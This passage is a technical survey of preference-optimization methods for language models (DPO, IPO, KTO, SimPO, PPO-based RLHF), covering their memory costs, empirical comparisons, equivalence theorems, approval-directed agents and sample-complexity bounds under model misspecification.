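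*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) traces the problem to DPO's loss, which simplifies a term that should cover all responses. Restoring the full term determines the missing probabilities, but the term sums over every possible response, so the method has to approximate it.

### Variants of direct policy learning

When everyone prefers the same response, DPO keeps widening the gap between the two log-ratios, however large β is. Identity preference optimization (IPO), by Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, instead gives the gap a target of 1/(2β) and penalizes the squared distance from it. With β at 0.1 the target is 5, which means the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one should rise to about 148 times their reference value and then stop. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) notes that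 IPO does not assume the Bradley-Terry model. IPO does not solve the problem of response C, however. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes that it controls the ratio between two responses without keeping either one's probability near the reference, and Song and colleagues prove that an IPO policy can also drift from the reference without limit.

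Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) needs only single responses labeled good or bad, which are cheaper to collect than comparisons. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) bases the method on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiments with money, the median person gave a loss 2.25 times the weight of an equal gain. KTO's reference point is the average implicit reward of the policy's own responses. The method subtracts this average from a response's implicit reward and passes the difference through the logistic function, so examples far from the reference point have little effect on training. Developers can also weight good and bad examples differently. When Ethayarajh and colleagues split each comparison into one good and one bad example, KTO did at least as well as DPO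 on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. It still matched DPO when they removed up to 90% of the good examples from its training data.

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) removes the reference policy. DPO's implicit reward measures how much more probable a response has become relative to that policy, but a chatbot's output depends on how probable the response is now. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred response a probability of 0.01 and the rejected one 0.05, and DPO changes these to 0.02 and 0.04. The implicit reward now ranks the preferred response higher, but the trained policy is still twice as likely to generate the rejected one. In DPO's training data, Meng and colleagues found that the rejected response had the higher average log-probability per token in almost half of the pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly.

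SimPO uses this per-token average as its reward, multiplied by β, and requires the preferred response to lead by a margin γ:

loss = −log σ(β × average log π of y_w − β × average log π of y_l − γ)

Averaging matters because a response's total log-probability falls as the response gets longer. In one setting, removing averaging cut SimPO's win rate from 21.5% to 11.9% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges chatbot answers. The model trained without averaging also wrote long, repetitive text.

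SimPO's loss has no reference model, so nothing in it keeps the policy near its starting point. Meng and colleagues found that the policy stayed fairly close anyway when they used a small learning rate and varied data, but they warn that it could in principle reach a low loss while its text degenerates. *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) reports scores that suggest a milder drawback. On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, SimPO scored higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 (32.1 to 26.8) but lower on a school mathematics test (36.6 to 41.8). An 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern with smaller gaps.

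Contrastive preference learning extends the idea to tasks with many steps, such as controlling a robot. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, start from the regret model, which measures each clip against the best possible behaviour. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), this model described real people's choices better than the sum of rewards did. Regret depends on the optimal advantage of each action. In a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards some randomness, the optimal advantage has a simple relation to the best policy:

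optimal advantage of an action = α × log π*(action | state)

Here α sets how strongly the objective favours randomness. Substituting this into the regret model expresses preferences between clips in terms of the policy alone, much as DPO's substitution does for responses. Suppose the policy assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 to the three actions in one clip, and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 to those in another. The products are 0.1 and 0.01. With α at 1 and no discounting of later steps, the policy implies that a person prefers the first clip 91% of the time. Training adjusts the policy until its predictions fit the recorded choices.

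The method needs no reward model, value function or model of the environment. On simulated robot-arm tasks with camera images, it matched earlier methods based on reinforcement learning while running 1.6 times as fast with a quarter of the parameters. But Hejna and colleagues show that many policies can fit a finite dataset equally well, including some that strongly favour actions outside the data, which is also a problem with DPO.

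### Memory and computation

PPO training keeps four networks in memory, while DPO keeps two (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). In a common setup, a network being trained takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, for its weights, gradients and optimizer state, while a frozen network takes about 2. The table applies these figures to networks of 8 billion parameters each. It leaves out the memory for the text being processed, and real reward models and critics may be smaller than the policy.

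| Method | Networks in training | Frozen networks | Rough memory | Samples new text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with PPO | Policy, critic | Reward model, reference | 288 GB | Yes |
| RLHF with RLOO or GRPO | Policy | Reward model, reference | 160 GB | Yes |
| DPO, IPO, KTO | Policy | Reference | 144 GB | No |
| SimPO | Policy | None | 128 GB | No |

By this estimate, DPO needs half as much memory as PPO, but most of the reduction comes from dropping the critic. RLHF without a critic needs only slightly more memory than DPO, although developers must also train the reward model beforehand.

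Dropping the reference model saves less. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO used about 10% less memory and 20% less running time than an ordinary DPO implementation on an 8-billion-parameter model. The number of gigabytes saved grows with the size of the model, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts it at 70 to 140 GB for 70 billion parameters. DPO can save the same memory by computing the reference's probabilities for the whole dataset in advance and then unloading the reference, though Meng and colleagues say this is not standard practice.

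Sampling accounts for much of the remaining difference in computation, and Ethayarajh and colleagues say it is the main reason RLHF is slow. A language model generates one token at a time, so a 500-token response takes 500 sequential passes through the network. DPO already has the full text of both responses, so it can compute the probabilities of all the tokens in a response in a single pass. Each comparison takes two passes through the policy and two through the reference, plus the policy update.

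RLHF takes more computation, but its policy can train on prompts for which nobody has compared responses, because the reward model scores the policy's responses. DPO learns only from prompts that already have comparisons, unless developers collect new comparisons of the policy's latest responses.

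## Whether a separate reward model adds anything

When researchers have trained language models with both two-stage RLHF and DPO, RLHF has often done better. This is despite the fact that its reward model learns about people's preferences only from their comparisons, and DPO trains the policy directly on the same comparisons.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, use the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, to explain why it is puzzling that a separate reward model would help. A policy that depends on the comparisons only through the reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the reward model does, and the reward model cannot contain more than the comparisons do. New responses from the policy add no such information, because the reward model labels them rather than a person.

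The inequality limits how much information there is, but not how easily a learner can use it. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, but most people would still find it useful to be told that they are 89 and 97. Similarly, a reward model might make the information in preference data easier for a policy to use.

### Early comparisons of PPO and DPO

In 2024, Xu and colleagues noted that ChatGPT and Claude were trained with PPO, while the best results on academic benchmarks often came from DPO. They trained the same starting models with PPO, DPO and iterative DPO. In iterative DPO, the policy generates new responses, a reward model scores them to form pairs of better and worse responses, and DPO trains the policy on those pairs.

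One dialogue experiment used a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and a dataset of about 170,000 comparisons. On average, a reward model not used in training gave the starting model's responses a score of 0.53, DPO's 0.61, iterative DPO's 0.68 and PPO's 0.72. When GPT-4 compared PPO's and DPO's responses directly, it preferred PPO's 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and called the rest ties.

On a dataset about safety, DPO's results depended heavily on the starting model and the data. Starting from a model trained on general instructions, PPO gave safe responses 99.5% of the time and DPO only 55%. DPO reached 72% when the starting model was first trained to imitate safe responses from the dataset, and 96% when the researchers also dropped every pair whose responses were both safe or both unsafe. Iterative DPO reached 99.9%, but the dataset's official scoring model rated PPO's responses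 as much more helpful.

PPO's largest lead was in programming. On a set of competition problems, the 34-billion-parameter starting model solved 15.2%, PPO raised this to 22.4%, and iterative DPO lowered it to 3.2%. Plain DPO solved none and produced a lot of meaningless code. But the rewards here came from running each program on test cases, not from a learned reward model, so the results cannot show whether such a model helps.

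Tuning also made a large difference. A basic version of PPO with a batch size of 64 solved 18.0% of introductory problems on another programming benchmark, down from 38.6% before PPO training. The researchers raised this to 44.4% by normalizing the advantages (how much better each response did than expected), using larger batches and slowly updating the reference policy. A comparison with less carefully tuned PPO could therefore easily have favoured DPO.

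The gap was much smaller in a broader test the same year. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter model with both methods on each of five preference datasets. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average, and the choice of dataset mattered more than the algorithm. Larger reward models helped little outside mathematics, although one might expect them to help generally if PPO's lead came from the reward model.

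More recent results on small models show no consistent winner between PPO and DPO. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) reports average scores over eight kinds of task, including mathematics, coding and writing. On SmolLM-3B, PPO scored 4.94, the original model 4.84 and DPO 4.70. On Llama-3.2-3B the order was reversed, with DPO at 6.45, the original model at 6.33 and PPO at 6.23.

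### Separating the reward model from fresh samples

Comparisons of PPO and DPO usually change two things at once. PPO uses a separate reward model and trains on on-policy data, while ordinary DPO does neither. A win for PPO could therefore come from either difference or both.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the source of the rewards fixed and varied only how often they updated the model that wrote the training responses. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In offline DPO, this model wrote all the responses before training began. In online DPO, the policy wrote new responses after every update. In semi-online DPO, the model that wrote the responses received the policy's latest parameters only every 5, 10 or 100 updates. A reward model scored the chat responses, and a program checked the answers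 to mathematics problems.

| Training method | Chat: win rate on AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4o | Mathematics: accuracy on Math500 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 32.0% | 47.4% |
| Offline DPO | 39.4% | 53.7% |
| Semi-online DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 61.1% | 57.2% |
| Online DPO | 62.8% | 58.7% |
| GRPO | 59.1% | 58.1% |

Offline DPO used the same scorer as the other methods, so its lower results cannot be due to the lack of a reward model. With fresh samples, DPO did about as well as GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Some of the improvement in chat may come from exploiting the reward model, which favoured long responses, although the benchmark corrects for length.

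Fresh samples do not always help. *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports that, for a lightly trained 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, DPO worked better on pairs written by a much stronger 72-billion-parameter model than on pairs written by the Mistral model itself. On-policy pairs worked better for two models that had already had thorough instruction training. The quality of the responses can evidently matter more than their source when the policy is still weak.

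Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, examined what the preference model contributes. They used a large reward model as a simulated person to label all the comparisons and grade the trained policies, so they knew the true preferences exactly. Offline DPO, iterative DPO and iterative DPO's explicit preference model all started from the same Pythia language model (1.4 or 2.8 billion parameters) and learned from the same initial comparisons.

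Iterative DPO performed better at both sizes. The explicit preference model also predicted the simulated person's choice probabilities more accurately than DPO's implicit reward, and it judged newly generated responses better. Zhang and colleagues accept that on-policy data probably explains part of the gap, but conclude that the explicit model is also an important factor.

They then built DP3O, a method that uses an explicit preference model without fresh samples. The model replaces each recorded choice with a probability, and the policy trains on the original responses with these softer labels. If the model predicts that 73% of people would choose one response over the other, the loss on that label is lowest when the gap in implicit reward is 1. With the recorded choice alone, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew. DP3O performed about as well as iterative DPO and took about 42% less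 time to train. But the preference model comes from a separate "helper" class of language models, so some of the benefit may come from what the helper learned before it saw any comparisons.

### When both methods must produce the same policy

The results of Zhang and colleagues are even harder to explain, because their explicit reward model and their policy started from the same network and learned from the same comparisons. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, this should lead to identical policies.

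Their simplest theorem leaves out the reference policy and replaces the penalty for drift with a bonus for randomness, measured by the policy's entropy H. Any policy defines a score for each response, namely the logarithm of its probability. Direct policy learning finds the policy π̂ whose scores best explain the comparisons, and the first stage of RLHF finds the reward model whose scores best explain them. If both can represent the same scoring functions, minimizing the same loss gives the same function. The reward of a response is then log π̂(y | x), and the second stage maximizes

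E[log π̂(y | x)] + H(π) = −KL(π ‖ π̂)

Here E is the average over responses from the policy π. The right-hand side is highest when π equals π̂, so the second stage produces the same policy as direct learning. For example, if direct learning gives three responses probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the reward model scores them −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30, and reinforcement learning recovers the original probabilities from these scores. A similar theorem applies to DPO and RLHF with a reference policy.

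The theorems hold for any number of comparisons, even if those comparisons cover few of the possible responses. A lack of data alone therefore cannot explain the gap, and at least one of the premises must fail in practice.

One premise is that the model classes match, meaning that the reward model can represent exactly the scoring functions that the policy can. This may well be false even when developers build both from the same language model, because the two compute scores differently. A reward model processes the whole response before giving a single score, while a policy's score is a sum over tokens, and the network computes each term without access to the tokens that follow.

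The theorems also assume that each training stage finds the best possible solution, but real training stops well short of this. When Swamy and colleagues continued training a DPO policy with the help of a reward model, the policy improved even on the objective that both methods share, which combines fit to the comparisons with closeness to the reference policy.

The version with a reference policy also requires realizability, meaning that the network can represent the best of all possible policies. If it cannot, the policy class is misspecified, and the two methods can reach different policies even with unlimited data.

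The proofs also assume, for simplicity, that there is only one best solution. If there are several, the two methods share the same set of best solutions but may arrive at different ones. This could happen with responses A, B and C when no comparison involves C.

A result from May 2026 adds a condition on the reference policy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the methods are equivalent only if, for every comparison in the data,

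log(π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) > −(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) / β

RLHF's best policy favours the preferred response only if the reward is enough to overcome any preference the reference model has for the rejected one. If the reward gap is 1 and β is 0.5, the best policy raises the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If the reference model is ten times as likely to write the rejected response as the preferred one, the best policy is still about 1.35 times as likely to write it. With the same reward gap and β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, so the condition fails only when the reference model favours the rejected response extremely strongly or the reward gap is small.

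Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF optimize different objectives when the condition fails, but their equations seem to support a weaker claim. They acknowledge that RLHF's best policy also favours the rejected response in such cases. If people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the DPO loss in the example is lowest at the same ratio of 1.35, so the ideal solutions still agree. When the condition fails, this shared solution ranks the two responses the wrong way round.

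They also argue that DPO can get stuck on the wrong ranking because its updates weaken as it approaches the right one. In the example, the weight on the pair falls from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.24 when the two responses become equally probable, which slows training but does not stop it.

### Explanations tested on summaries

To find out why practice differs from theory, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize forum posts. They used about 93,000 comparisons and had GPT-4o judge the summaries. They trained every policy with DPO, so a difference between PPO and DPO could not affect the results.

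The offline version trained on the original comparisons. For the online version, they first trained a reward model on those comparisons, starting from the same language model. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and the worst. All other settings stayed the same. The online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and this gap stayed roughly constant as they varied the number of comparisons. A reward model could also improve a policy that DPO had already trained on the same comparisons, and this worked better than giving DPO a second pass through the data.

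An obvious explanation is that a policy learns more from its own responses than from old ones. Swamy and colleagues object that the reward model labels all the new responses, so they add no information about people's preferences. With enough computation, one could find the best policy for the reward model without sampling from the policy at all. But redundant information can still be useful, which weakens both this objection and the information-loss argument.

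It also applies less well to the experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues. Their program checked each new mathematics answer against the correct one, so every fresh sample added information. Another team had built their chat reward model, which may have contained information about preferences that the starting model's responses did not. Fresh samples could therefore have helped more in these experiments than they did with the summaries.

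DPO's weaker control over drift may also be a cause. Raheja and Pochhi summarize a theorem by Song and colleagues that DPO needs comparisons covering the responses of every possible policy, while online methods need comparisons covering only those of the best policy. However, earlier experiments found that adding a drift penalty computed on fresh samples closes only part of the gap. SimPO has no reference policy and still does well on several benchmarks. The online and offline versions in the summarization experiments also used the same form of regularization.

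Perhaps the extra samples make the policy easier to train, much as filling in a few more squares makes a sudoku easier even if the original clues already determine the answer. The researchers tested this by having the policy also summarize posts from another dataset, which nearly tripled the number of posts, but the win rate barely changed. This makes the explanation less likely, though the first batch of samples may already have provided most of the benefit.

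Swamy and colleagues also tested whether reward models help because they make better use of varied data. The original comparisons came from many different policies, so they created a narrower dataset in which the starting policy wrote every summary and GPT-4o chose the winners. A reward model trained on this dataset still improved the DPO policy.

The last of these explanations is that reward models generalize better to unfamiliar responses. The team compared an ordinary reward model with two scorers computed from policies, one of them DPO's implicit reward, which uses the reference policy. When each was used to pick the best of many new summaries, the ordinary reward model did best and DPO's implicit reward did worst. But the order was the same on held-out comparisons from the original dataset, so the difference is already present on familiar responses. Better generalization may be real,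 but it doesn't explain why a reward model learns more from the same comparisons.

### Judging may be easier to learn than producing

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that a good judge of summaries is simpler than a good writer of them. Computer scientists believe that many problems have this property, called a generation-verification gap. For example, checking a completed sudoku takes much less time than filling one in.

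In a maze, for example, a reward model only has to check that a route reaches the exit without going through a wall, while a policy has to pick the right turn at every junction. Someone could learn to judge any route from a few successful ones, but would need many more examples to learn the right turn everywhere.

Text generation has a similar structure, because the value of a token depends on how the response might continue:

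value of a token = log of the sum of e^(reward) over all responses that continue from it

The formula applies to the version with an entropy bonus. The reward model has to learn only the reward of a finished response, while a policy has to learn the result of this sum at every step. One can convert exactly between the two, but only the conversion from policy to reward is easy. Converting the reward to a policy means solving a reinforcement learning problem, which the second stage of RLHF does.

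According to this hypothesis, the first stage finds a fairly simple reward function that fits the comparisons, so the second stage only has to consider policies that are optimal for simple reward functions. DPO searches among all policies, so it needs more comparisons to narrow them down. A further theorem shows that two-stage RLHF gives the same result as direct learning restricted to the smaller set of policies. The proof assumes that the network can represent the best policy for the simple reward and that the reward implied by the restricted policy is simple.

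The hypothesis also depends on training favouring simple functions, because reward models in practice are often as large as the policy and could represent very complicated ones. A fair amount of evidence suggests that neural networks have this bias, but researchers disagree about why.

Swamy and colleagues looked for evidence against their hypothesis in three ways, first by checking whether judging summaries is simple. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of many summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one was no better. This fits the hypothesis, since a small network can apparently do the judging.

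The next experiment used two-word summaries. Writing two words requires hardly any planning, so judging a summary should no longer be much easier than writing one. The online version's advantage shrank to about one percentage point. The hypothesis predicts this result, but an explanation based on drift would too, because shorter summaries leave far fewer possible responses outside the data.

The last test made judging harder by replacing the preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with one written by a person. To score a new summary exactly, a reward model would need the person's summary, and any model that had it could copy it out. The online version had no advantage. This again fits the explanation, but a reward model that cannot predict the human summary of a new post would be a poor guide under almost any other explanation too.

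Several tests could therefore have refuted the hypothesis but did not, though they covered only one task and used fairly small models. Its prediction that the advantage disappears with unlimited comparisons remains untested. The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment also limits how broadly the hypothesis can be applied, since DPO's implicit reward learned to recognize correct routes even though the policy could not produce them.

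Zhang and colleagues provide separate evidence that explicit preferences are easier to learn. But DP3O passes this advantage to the policy through softer labels, without reinforcement learning. Swamy and colleagues had doubted there was a practical way to do this except by optimizing a policy against a simple reward model.

### Learning goals or learning policies

In 2000, Ng and Russell argued for inverse reinforcement learning over imitation on the grounds that goals are simpler than behaviour. In chess, one sentence is enough to state the goal of checkmating the opponent's king, but a policy has to give a move for every position.

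A goal produces good behaviour only when combined with a world model and enough planning. Chess programs and language models start with the world model, so only the planning remains. A robot may also have to learn how the world responds to its actions. The goal and the world model together can then be more complicated than a good policy. For example, a thermostat's rule is much simpler than a description of how heat moves through a house and what temperatures its residents like.

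Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from comparisons of video clips, replied to this argument in *Learn policies or goals?*, an Arbital essay defending approval-directed agents. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes such an agent, Arthur, and a human overseer, Hugh. For each possible action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate it after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent would instead choose the action it expected to lead to the best outcome.

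Unlike a policy trained with DPO, Arthur has an explicit model of preferences, because he predicts whether Hugh would approve even of actions Arthur will never take. But the model covers only Hugh's approval of actions, and Arthur does not need a separate ranking of outcomes.

Christiano replies to the argument from simplicity that Arthur, the approval-seeking agent, can learn goals too. A person who had to win the approval of an alien overseer could sensibly watch the aliens, infer what they value and help them get it. Similarly, a capable agent can infer goals if that is the easiest way to predict approval. It can also depart from the inferred goal when it predicts that the overseer would object to the result, whereas an agent built to maximize that goal would carry on. Christiano therefore regards learning goals and seeking approval as complementary.

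Critics also point out that ratings of an AI's decisions are expensive, while data on what people do and on what causes what is already plentiful. Christiano answers that Arthur, the AI, can learn from all of this data. It needs only enough ratings to confirm a few general ideas, such as that Hugh, its human overseer, approves of actions that lead to outcomes he wants.

The objection that Arthur's decisions can be no better than Hugh's judgement is harder to answer. Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both of them, so he would pass over a brilliant chess move that Hugh could not appreciate. Christiano suggests several ways to raise this limit. The ratings are mostly hypothetical, so Arthur can predict what Hugh would say after hours of thought, with assistants and powerful computers. Hugh could rate small steps in Arthur's reasoning instead of the final move. He could also work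 with another approval-directed agent to oversee a more capable one. This last idea works only if each team can judge the next agent's actions well enough, which Christiano hopes for but does not prove.

Much also depends on whether Hugh's ratings reflect how much is at stake or only identify the best action. Say Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and stopping only 0.01, so Arthur drives. If Hugh instead gives 0.995 for stopping when the bridge is safe, stopping has a slightly higher expected rating than driving.

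Arthur might also develop goals of his own, because pursuing goals could help him predict ratings. Christiano proposes that Arthur choose his internal steps by approval as well, so that he does a calculation because Hugh would approve of it. Christiano thinks the most important open question about the proposal is probably whether anyone can build an intelligent agent this way without introducing goals.

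The reply to the argument from simplicity depends on the learner being able to discover that inferring goals would help. Christiano claims this only for capable agents and over the long run. The Pythia models in the summarization experiments were much less capable. DPO could have produced any policy that two-stage RLHF could, but it did worse until the researchers trained a separate reward model on the same comparisons. For models like these, at least, training worked better with an explicit step for learning what people want.

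## How much data each approach needs, and the cost of a wrong model

In the summarization experiments, policies learned more from a fixed set of comparisons when researchers first trained a reward model on them. Theorists have tried to work out how general this advantage is by deriving each method's sample complexity, the number of comparisons it needs to bring its error below a given level. They also study what happens when a model class is misspecified, so that no amount of data leads to the correct model. Models of the environment and of the person can also reduce the amount of data needed, but these results concern only models of preferences.

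### Error bounds for linear models

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simplified version of both methods. The reward model scores each response with a weighted sum of numerical features, such as length or politeness. The policy computes a weighted sum of its own features and turns it into probabilities. The reward model has d_R weights to learn, and the policy has d_P. In this setup, true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula.

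The error is the expected reward of the best possible policy minus that of the learned policy. With n comparisons and perfect optimization, leaving out constants and logarithms, it is of the order

RLHF: √(d_R / n) + drift cost

DPO: d_P / (βn) + drift cost

The first term in each line comes from limited data. The drift cost arises because both methods maximize reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference policy, while the error counts only reward. The drift cost is at most about β times the best policy's KL divergence from the reference. One of the omitted constants grows when the two responses in each pair hardly differ in some feature, such as politeness.

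Four times as many comparisons halve the first term for RLHF but cut it to a quarter for DPO, so DPO seems to learn faster. However, its first term also has β in the denominator. Suppose both models have 100 weights, people have made 10,000 comparisons, and the best policy's divergence from the reference is 1. RLHF's first term is then 0.1 for every value of β. DPO's depends heavily on β:

| β | DPO's error from limited data | Drift cost (at most) | Total |
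|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 |

With β at 1, DPO's error from limited data is a tenth of RLHF's, but the penalty may keep the policy too close to the reference to improve at all. The best β is √(d_P/n), which is 0.1 here. With a million comparisons, the best β falls to 0.01 and the total error to 0.02. A hundred times as much data therefore reduces the error tenfold, the same rate as for RLHF. If β had stayed at 0.1, the error from limited data would have fallen to 0.001, but the drift term would have remained at 0.1.

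In this analysis, setting β close to zero avoids the loss from drift in RLHF, because the accuracy of the reward model does not depend on β. Developers cannot easily do this in practice, since they need the penalty that β controls to limit over-optimization.

When β is set to its best value for DPO, the main difference between the methods is the size of the model each one learns. If the reward model has 100 weights and the policy has 10,000, DPO's error is ten times RLHF's on the same data, and DPO needs 100 times as many comparisons to reach the same error. Nika and colleagues think the reward model and policy may be similar in size when the system gives a single response. They expect a larger difference in tasks with many steps, and they extend their bounds to such tasks when each action has only one possible outcome.

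They also conclude that RLHF has the smaller error when there are fewer comparisons than weights, as is usual for language models. The bounds give little support for this. With fewer comparisons than weights, √(d_R/n) is greater than 1, but no policy can have an error above 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. In addition, the DPO bound applies only above a minimum number of comparisons.

The bounds so far assume a perfect optimizer. For gradient descent, Nika and colleagues prove that the optimization error shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/n per step for the reward model and 1 − β/n for DPO. With β at 0.1, DPO therefore needs about ten times as many steps to guarantee a given precision.

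### Four combinations of right and wrong models

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, studied misspecification separately from limited data. They assumed unlimited comparisons and perfect optimization, and judged each policy by the true reward minus the drift penalty, which is the objective that RLHF and DPO share. In the table, a reward class is right if it contains the true reward function, and a policy class is right if it contains the best policy.

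| | Reward class right | Reward class wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy class right** | Tie: both methods find the best policy | DPO does at least as well as RLHF, and sometimes better |
| **Policy class wrong** | RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and sometimes better | Either can win; if the two classes match, RLHF and DPO tie, and online DPO can beat both |

The tie in the first cell is the equivalence under ideal conditions that Swamy and colleagues also proved.

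A small example shows why RLHF does better when only the policy class is wrong. A prompt has two good responses, each with a reward of 12, and a bad one with a reward of 0. The reference policy gives each response a probability of one third, and β is 1. The policy's features place the bad response exactly halfway between the good ones, so the policy can make one good response more probable than the bad one only by making the other good response less probable than the bad one by the same factor. That factor cannot exceed 7.4.

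Under these restrictions, the best policy gives one of the good responses 87% of the probability and the bad one 12%. RLHF finds this policy because it first learns the true rewards and then searches the available policies for the one with the highest reward. The policy's reward is 9.9 after the drift penalty.

DPO instead looks for the policy whose implicit rewards best predict people's choices. Comparisons of the two good responses with the bad one favour equal shifts in opposite directions. When people compare the good responses with each other, they choose each equally often. The best fit is therefore the reference policy, which is worth only 8.

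Online DPO gets stuck at the same point. Shi and colleagues prove this for PILAF, a method for choosing new pairs that makes online DPO's objective approximate the true one when both classes are right. Fresh samples helped a lot in the chat and mathematics experiments, but they cannot always make up for a policy class that is too weak.

DPO does better if the restriction applies to the reward model instead. Suppose the policy can give the three responses any probabilities, but the reward model must score the bad response at the average of the good ones. The reward model that best fits people's choices then gives all three responses the same score, so RLHF stays at the reference policy. DPO finds the best policy because its implicit reward is unrestricted.

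Nika and colleagues show that, in their linear setting, a reward class whose closest function is off by up to ε adds 2ε to RLHF's error bound, however many comparisons are collected. The corresponding term for DPO shrinks if β falls as the data grows.

Developers who use a small reward model to save computation run a realistic risk of choosing a wrong reward class. OpenAI, for example, trained its 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. But Shi and colleagues argue that the policy class is wrong more often, because a policy has to represent something more complicated than a reward.

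When both classes are wrong, the result depends on how they are wrong. If the reward model can represent exactly the same functions as DPO's implicit reward, RLHF and DPO learn the same reward and end with the same policy, and online DPO can do better than either. Shi and colleagues showed this by changing the rewards in their example to 24, 12 and 0 and restricting the reward model in the same way as the policy. RLHF and ordinary DPO then give the best response a probability of about 59%, and online DPO gives it 87%.

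Online DPO does better here because its comparisons change as the policy does. The restricted policy can make the best response more likely only by making the second-best less likely. Comparisons between the second-best and worst responses count against this change, and ordinary DPO keeps giving them the same weight. Online DPO samples both responses in each comparison from the current policy. As the policy produces the second-best and worst responses less often, comparisons between them become rare.

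Online DPO has a slight advantage here because it gets true preferences for its new pairs, while RLHF's reward model learns only from pairs that the reference policy generated. Developers could also collect new comparisons for a reward model, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017.

If the two classes are wrong in different ways, either method can produce the better policy, depending on which learns the more useful reward. A better fit to the comparisons does not guarantee a better policy. In one of Shi and colleagues' constructions, RLHF has the larger reward class and fits people's choices more closely than DPO does, but ends with a slightly worse policy.

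*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of these methods, recommends explicit reward models when robustness to misspecification is a main concern, and DPO when the policy can represent people's preferences well. This advice fits cases where the policy class is misspecified, but when the reward class is misspecified, the explicit reward model is the source of the error.

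Shi and colleagues tested their four cases on GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019 with 774 million parameters. A separate network that scores harmlessness provided the true rewards. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer.

RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was weak, and worse when only the reward model was weak, as the theory predicts. The methods also differed when both were weak, which Shi and colleagues attribute to an especially poor reward model. When both were strong, RLHF's lead grew with the scale of the rewards. This also fits their analysis, because online DPO's objective can depart further from the true one when rewards are large. But in the tests with a strong reward model, RLHF used the scoring network itself, so it could not make mistakes in learning a reward.

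### Rewards that depend on few features

RLHF can also need fewer comparisons when both classes are right and have the same number of weights. Shi and colleagues prove this for a task with two-token responses. The first token has d features, but only k of them directly affect its reward. The second token adds a reward that depends on a single feature.

A reward model has to find only the k weights that matter for the first token. A policy has to learn the token's value, which also depends on how the response might continue:

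value of the first token = its own reward + log(average of e^(reward of the second token))

The formula sets β to 1 and averages over the second tokens that the reference policy would write. In the constructed task, the value of continuing depends on all d features of the first token, so the policy has to learn d weights even though the direct reward depends on only k.

Shi and colleagues measure the error as the average squared mistake in the reward gaps between compared responses. With n comparisons, and again without constants, they prove that

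error of reward learning ≤ k × log d / n

error of DPO ≥ d / n

If 50 of 1,000 features matter, k × log d is about 345, compared with d = 1,000, so reward learning needs roughly a third as many comparisons as DPO for the same error. If only 10 matter, it needs about a fourteenth as many. The advantage disappears at around 145 relevant features. These estimates leave out constant factors, which could easily outweigh a threefold difference.

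The theorem also assumes a reward learner that would be too slow to run. To reach the rate above, the learner has to know k and consider every set of 50 features out of 1,000, about 10⁸⁵ sets. A practical alternative penalizes the sizes of the weights, which pushes most of them towards zero, but the upper bound on its error is larger, of order √(k × log d / n).

The lower limit on DPO's error also holds only when n is at least of order d² × log d, or about 7 million comparisons in the example. With that many comparisons, the impractical learner has an error of 0.00005 and DPO has at least 0.00014, but the practical learner's error is guaranteed only to be at most 0.007. The practical learner may well do better than that, but the theorem does not show that it beats DPO at sample sizes where the limit on DPO applies.

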